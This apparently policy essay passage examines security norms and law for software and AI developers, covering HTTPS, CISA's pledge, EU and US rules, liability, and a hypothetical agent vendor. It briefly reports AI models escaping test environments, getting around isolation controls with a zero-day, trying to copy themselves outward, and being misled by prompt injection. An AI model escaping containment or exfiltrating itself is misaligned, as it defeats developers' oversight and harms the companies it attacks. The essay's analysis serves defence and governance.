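Encrypted web traffic spread much faster. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a website and a visitor's browser, so someone on the same café network can't read or change it. For years many sites didn't use it. The owner had to buy and install a certificate, while visitors got most of the benefit.

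Free certificates and browser warnings changed that. From December 2015, the non-profit service Let's Encrypt offered anyone a free certificate that software could install and renew automatically. In January 2017, Google's Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the warning in stages, reaching all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

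By then, 83 of the 100 most popular websites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 about two years earlier, according to Google. Let's Encrypt, using data from the Firefox browser, reported that the share of page loads that were encrypted rose from 58% in June 2017 to 81% in early 2020. Nobody can say how much of this growth the warnings caused, because encryption was already growing before they appeared, certificates had become free, and Google had been giving encrypted sites a small advantage in its search results since 2014.

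But the warnings solved two of the problems in the game. A browser checks every page automatically, so a careless site is almost certain to be caught. The browser also penalizes that site whether or not other sites are careful, so the warnings work more like legal penalties than like punishment by peers. A few companies could impose these penalties because nearly everyone reaches the web through their software.

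Google still had to wait for other sites to adopt encryption. If Chrome had warned people about every unencrypted page in 2014, they would have seen the warning on most of the web and learned to ignore it. As more sites switched, the remaining unencrypted ones stood out and stronger warnings became practical.

Web encryption was easier to establish as a norm because it is simple to observe. A browser can detect whether a connection is encrypted, but not whether the company at the other end stores passwords carelessly. Nor did encryption show that a website was legitimate, since criminals also got certificates for their fake bank websites.

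### CISA's Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 CISA announced that 68 companies had signed its *Secure by Design Pledge*, which aimed to improve security across the software industry. The companies agreed to work towards seven goals over the following year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication (logins that need more than a password), removing default passwords, and preventing whole classes of flaws. They promised a good-faith effort and public evidence of progress, but the pledge is voluntary and has no legal force.

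CISA had wanted firmer commitments. According to Cybersecurity Dive, industry executives resisted them because they feared the agency was starting to regulate software without admitting it. The softer version attracted many more companies. CISA later counted over 250 signers, and its list had 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026).

It is much harder to say what the signers did. Six months in, Jack Cable, who helped lead the programme, told The Record that it had "exceeded expectations" (*CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). Companies that spoke to The Record also described significant improvements (*These major software firms took CISA's secure-by-design pledge*). But Cable was assessing his own programme, and the companies were describing their own products. The companies had no common measure of progress, and nobody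 compared them with similar companies that hadn't signed.

Some of the reported changes were substantial. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to an announcement by the data company Snowflake that it would block logins that use only a password by November 2025. This would have protected many customers, but Snowflake already had a strong reason to do it, because in 2024 criminals had used stolen passwords to take data from many of its customers, including AT&T. The pledge may have led Snowflake to make the change earlier or commit to it more firmly, or Snowflake might have done the same without it.

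The programme then lost its leaders. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and the other two, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) links their departure to wider cuts at the agency. A month earlier, the software industry group BSA had asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it didn't mention the pledge. CISA's acting director said the agency was still committed to the principles but its approach would "evolve".

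More companies signed after the leaders had gone, which suggests that signing required little of them. In Bicchieri's terms, the pledge made clear what companies ought to do but gave them much less reason to believe that others were doing it. Customers can still use the public list of signers to ask a company for evidence that it kept its promise.

On November 9, 2026, Lord and Zabierek launched the Software Safety Institute, a non-profit that they hope will take this work further (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*). In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) write that the industry's incentives "reward speed to market over customer safety". AI is now finding the same classes of flaws that were most common 20 years ago, and the usual advice to install patches faster makes customers work harder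 because of mistakes they didn't make.

The institute plans to measure the state of software security, change the incentives and raise what the public expects of software makers. The pledge lacked measurement most of all. If the institute can show that most large companies have removed default passwords, for example, the rest will know they are in the minority. However, the institute has no power over companies, and it was asking for donations on its first day.

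### Few developers, and little that outsiders can see

AI development meets some of the conditions for a norm. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they deal with one another often enough to remember who cooperated. They can also organise quickly. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort to defend important open-source software against attackers who use AI. Its participants include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. This was easier than securing their own models, because they all use the same open-source code and none loses a lead by helping to fix it.

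The environment is also more hostile than it was in 2017. Developers know that states want their weights, and since the break-in at Hugging Face they know that their own models can attack other companies. They can't justify neglecting security as LessWrong did, on the grounds that few attackers would bother.

The norm's greatest weakness is that outsiders can't see who complies. By Anthropic's account, even RAND assessed the company without seeing its internal systems. Anyone can check whether a website is encrypted, but a rival can't check how many engineers have access to a model's weights. Duettmann and colleagues noted the same difficulty in 2017 with a proposal to limit the kinds of AI that companies may build. They thought hardware was fairly easy to monitor, but many limits on software would be hard to monitor or enforce. Outside auditors could help if companies gave them access and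 published comparable results.

Anthropic has admitted that no leading developer, itself included, has good enough security. That honesty helps the public, but competitors also learn from it that nobody is complying, and this belief keeps all of them careless. A company could soften the effect by also publishing what it has improved and what it will do next, with dates, so that others have some reason to expect change.

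Nobody in AI has the position that browser makers had on the web. Cloud providers and chip makers could refuse to serve careless developers, but some of them build leading models themselves or have invested billions in companies that do. Large customers have some power, and they will probably use it where they are at risk themselves. A bank has much more reason to ask whether an agent can leak its files than whether the developer can stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights, since most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people.

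Competitors in other countries may not care what American companies think of them. At the 2019 meeting, Brian Tse of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI proposed partnerships between Chinese and foreign laboratories. Duettmann and colleagues noted that no mechanism yet existed for coordinating with China to reduce AI risks. Moonshot's attempt to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a Chinese company may restrain itself without such a mechanism, though this achieved little on its own.

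Developers also don't agree on everything the norm would require. They know how to restrict an agent's access or keep weights off laptops, but nobody can yet say what it would mean to build a model that reliably resists malicious instructions. One company therefore can't fairly accuse another of failing to build one.

These difficulties vary greatly between measures. In 2018 Duettmann and colleagues recommended starting cooperation on concrete issues with lower stakes, to set a precedent for harder ones. A good candidate is the rule that test environments reach the internet only through a gateway that records traffic. It is cheap, an auditor could check it in a day, and a developer gains little by ignoring it. In the game, if skipping the work against a careful rival had a payoff of 8 instead of 14, any penalty above 1 would make the careful outcome stable, and peer disapproval might be a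 large enough penalty.

At the other extreme, Level 5 protection for weights may be so expensive that a developer would gain far more by skipping it than it could lose in reputation. A norm might sustain this spending once most developers had made it, but they are unlikely to start unless a government requires the protection or helps pay for it.

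## Guidelines, standards and laws that ask for built-in security

A government can require all AI developers to adopt a protection that none of them would pay for alone. Since 2023, governments have issued many documents calling for AI developers to build security into their systems. These documents differ in whom they apply to, what developers must do before building or releasing a system, who checks that they have done it, and what happens if they don't.

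### Voluntary guidelines

In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which agencies from 18 countries, not including China, endorsed. For the design stage, the guidelines advise developers to write a threat model, consider security when they choose a model, and restrict any actions the AI can trigger, such as changing files. This was good advice for AI agents, which few people used at the time.

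The UK government followed in January 2025 with a voluntary code of practice of 13 principles. It is more exact than the guidelines. For instance, a developer that claims to follow it must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that April and later into a full European standard. A standard is easier to use than a guideline because a bank, for example, can cite it by number in a contract with a supplier.

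Some guidance is meant for companies that buy or install AI. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries released guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry effort involving Nvidia and Cisco, introduced its SAFE guidelines along with open tools for securing agents (Kerravala, 2026, *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*). The alliance argues that companies can inspect open tools for themselves. That helps buyers who have the staff to do it, but buyers usually can't change how the developer built the model.

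### European law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to making security by design a legal duty. It covers nearly all hardware and software products sold in the EU, from baby monitors to desktop programs. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks and use that assessment from the planning stage onwards. Most of the Act's duties begin on December 11, 2027.

The Act generally does not cover a service that customers reach only through a website, but servers that a product needs in order to work count as part of the product. An agent sold as a desktop app is therefore covered, along with the model on the developer's servers, while the same agent offered only through a website may not be.

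The Act's first annex, reproduced in *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), requires products to have secure default settings and to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". If a program contains 300 open-source components, each with an independent 1% chance of having a known, unpatched flaw on release day, the chance that it has no such flaws is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Many of these flaws won't break the rule, because it covers only those an attacker could use in practice.

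Prompt injection is a harder case, since it is widely known and attackers can use it in practice. It isn't clear yet how regulators will apply the rule to agents. A strict reading would ban most of them. A more sensible reading would let a developer sell an agent that strangers can deceive, provided the rest of the design keeps a deceived agent from doing serious harm. Under that reading, the law would favour designs like CaMeL over filters.

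Under reporting duties in force since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product, or of a severe incident, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days after a fix is available. The 24- and 72-hour deadlines run from when the manufacturer learns of the problem, so the rule does little about companies that don't look for problems.

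The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, to make them resist attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards weren't ready. An amendment in July postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The EU will treat a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity duties too, so developers shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice.

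Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate legal duty to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, and developers that sign its security chapter must specify which types of attackers they intend to keep out, encrypt the weights, restrict access to them, and guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself to an outside system.

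The code's security requirements don't apply to any model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This made sense in 2025, because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But open-weight models have since improved so much that the exemption may now cover many closed models that are still dangerous. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a leading closed model from June at hacking, though a regulator would presumably compare more than one ability. Each strong open release lowers the security that the code requires of developers whose models are slightly less capable.

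### Advice and promises in the United States

Federal agencies have mostly given advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued in October, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this is the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, and that it came after models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of theirs over the summer.

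The guidance advises developers to give agents only the access a task needs, to run them on infrastructure used once and discarded, and to route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway. It also advises building a way to shut an agent down quickly. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which in effect includes the agent itself in the threat model.

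The guidance mainly covers actions that nobody told an agent to take. If a hidden instruction on a web page misleads an agent, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. A developer that followed all ten practices would still need a separate plan for prompt injection.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that the summer's problems were very new. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) argues that longstanding precautions could have prevented the breaches, and that developers noticed most of them late because they monitored their tests poorly. In September, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) had already urged legislators to base any rules on existing best practice. The framework's argument fits Anthropic's July incidents, which a misconfiguration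 made possible, better than the Hugging Face break-in, in which the models got around isolation controls and used a zero-day. Ordinary precautions would still have helped, but developers now need to test them against attackers as capable as the models.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerns how companies supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on a model during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

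It originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed to in December. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

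In two months, companies can write a policy or close a network connection, but they can't obtain chips that decrypt model weights only on the chip itself. The first standards will probably cover what companies can add to systems they already have. A roadmap could do more for security by design if it included decisions about buildings and hardware that are years from completion.

The government also tests some models before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes an NSA-led group working on a framework for up to 30 days of government access, under criteria that the White House intends to keep secret. The developer has finished training by the time this testing starts, so a bad result can lead to a delayed release or added filters, but changing what the model learned would be expensive. Other developers also can't design their models to meet criteria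 they haven't seen.

Meanwhile, federal purchasing rules have loosened. Under a 2022 policy, suppliers had to sign a form saying they followed NIST's practices for secure software development. In June 2025 Trump cancelled a plan for CISA to check the evidence behind these forms. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the government-wide requirement, which it considered burdensome and focused more on compliance than security. Each agency now decides what to ask for. CISA has also lost influence in AI policy. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no role for the agency in the administration's new AI task force.

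California's SB 53 is a binding law that covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 calculations, and it is stricter for those with high revenue (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The high-revenue developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

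| Text | Whom it binds | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Nobody, unless a contract requires them | Customers, if they ask | Perhaps a lost contract |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products sold in the EU | Usually the manufacturer, with outside assessors for some sensitive products; national authorities can investigate | An order to withdraw the product, or a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
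| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly their providers | Usually the provider; national authorities can investigate | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, most capable models | Their developers | The European Commission | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| October 2026 guidance | Nobody | Outside auditors, if the developer invites them | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by promise | Auditors whom the companies hire | Embarrassment |
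| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models | The state attorney general | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

RAND studied how governments enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that effective regulation needs four elements: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The October guidance contains good requirements but little else. The accord adds some verification. Only the European laws provide for all four, and most of the Cyber Resilience Act has not yet taken effect.

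Product laws also don't cover much of what happens before a sale. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, when there was no product on the market for a safety authority to withdraw. For this reason, Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky private uses as well as public releases. The October guidance addresses testing, but developers are free to ignore it.

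Calls for binding American rules have come from both Congress and industry. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the Trump administration for mandatory standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses and users to secure the systems they control. The request may be partly self-interested, because a large company can comply with such rules more easily than its smaller rivals can. But a developer might also ask for them because it wants to do the security work and fears that its rivals won't.

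### One agent in two markets

Suppose a company called Fennel, with $700 million in annual revenue, plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 calculations. It wants to sell an agent that reads customers' email and pays their invoices. The agent will be a desktop app connected to Fennel's servers, and sales will start in the United States and the EU in January 2028.

Fennel's first duties come before training. It has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10^25 threshold. It also has to protect the weights, and if it signs the code of practice, it must decide which attackers it intends to stop. If it chooses criminals and insiders, it must then decide where to keep the weights and which employees can access them, preferably before those employees build tools that depend on direct access.

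California requires Fennel to publish its approach to securing the weights, but largely lets the company choose the level of protection. Fennel could start from *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer.

Next, Fennel builds an environment for testing the agent. If Fennel follows the October guidance, it will connect the environment to the internet only through a monitored gateway and prepare a way to stop the agent. No federal rule prevents Fennel from skipping these steps to save two weeks.

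The Cyber Resilience Act matters most when Fennel designs the agent itself. The risk assessment required by the Act has to cover the possibility that a stranger's email could trigger a payment. Fennel might respond by separating the model that plans from the one that reads email, and by shipping the app set to pay only accounts the customer has already saved. The Act also normally requires at least five years of security support, so Fennel has to plan how to replace the model and update the app until 2033 without breaking its customers' work. ETSI's standard would lead to a similar design, but only a contract could make Fennel follow it.

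If Fennel also markets the agent for sorting job applications, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply, and Fennel will have to consider applicants who hide instructions in their CVs.

No US federal text requires Fennel to limit payments. Fennel hasn't signed the accord, and a federal agency that buys the agent may or may not ask how it was built. Fennel might still sell the European design to Americans, since maintaining two versions costs money. It could easily switch off the payment limit for them, because that is only a setting, but they would probably still get the separation between the two models, which is part of the architecture.

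### Paperwork, age and small developers

Schell's complaint about compliance still applies, and the White House budget office made a similar complaint about attestation forms. Fennel could copy METR's example and fill in its own name without changing its architecture.

Audits are supposed to catch this, but the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits, and an auditor might judge controls it had helped to design. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from people who sell audits, and strict rules would favour established firms like theirs. Their concern is still valid, because customers can't easily tell careful audits from careless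 ones, just as they can't easily tell secure agents from insecure ones. If a $200,000 audit and a $5 million audit earn the same label, few companies will pay for the more expensive one.

Better questions would reduce the paperwork problem more than longer forms would. An assessor could ask Fennel which parts of the design it changed because of the risk assessment, and then hire people to attack those parts. If Fennel changed nothing, either its first design was unusually good or it didn't use the assessment.

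The objection that laws age quickly is partly right. The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Act's main duties will start more than five years after the proposal. The American agencies issued their guidance about three months after the Hugging Face break-in, but it is not legally binding.

The principle of least privilege is over 50 years old and applies to AI agents unchanged, whereas a numerical threshold can become obsolete in a few years. If the number of calculations needed to train a model to a given level of ability halves every year, a model that took 10^26 calculations in 2025 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2029, below the EU's threshold. Laws last longer when they state what a design has to achieve and leave the methods to standards that engineers can revise.

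Small developers have a stronger complaint. If a proper risk assessment costs €150,000, that is about 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns €700 million and 7.5% for one that earns €2 million. The maximum fine under the Cyber Resilience Act is also more than seven times the smaller company's revenue, although authorities must consider its size and can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical help for businesses of all sizes.

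Unclear law can also burden small companies. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that privacy law rarely forbids companies from monitoring their AI agents, but uncertainty about it leads smaller companies to invest too little in logs and in detecting unusual behaviour. A clear rule could make that investment decision easier.

Exempting small companies altogether from rules on AI agents would be a mistake. A ten-person company whose app can read 50,000 mailboxes is as attractive to thieves as a large company with the same access. The rules could instead depend on what an agent can do, requiring a short assessment for a calendar assistant and a thorough one for an agent that moves money.

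### Making developers pay for the harm

Some people would rather hold companies liable for insecure products than tell them how to build secure ones. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for losses, and American courts often refuse claims for purely financial harm. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces the decades-long debate over liability, which revived when the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy called for it. But some senators now want to limit both lawsuits and enforcement by the states, which EPIC, a privacy group, opposes in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*.

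Liability has the advantage that legislators don't need to know which protections work. It also moves the cost of harm to the company that can prevent it. LessWrong's imagined security audit, for example, would be worth paying for if the site had to compensate its users.

In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold the US government systems with security flaws and misrepresented their security. A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, in products sold after December 9, 2026, and courts can consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it is defective. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss, so a customer whose AI agent paid a thief would need another legal basis to sue.

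Liability works much less well for very large harms. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1% chance each year of a theft of model weights that would cause $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Victims would also struggle to prove which stolen model an attacker had used, possibly years after the theft.

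When an agent pays the wrong account, there is a record of the payment, and the developer can usually afford the loss. Liability is therefore a reasonable way to make developers limit what agents can do, but weights and test environments need rules that apply before anything goes wrong. The 2023 strategy combined the two approaches by proposing to protect companies from lawsuits if they followed recognised secure development practices. This would give companies like Fennel a strong reason to adopt a standard such as ETSI's, but courts would have to decide whether a completed risk assessment was enough or whether the company had to show that it had changed the design.
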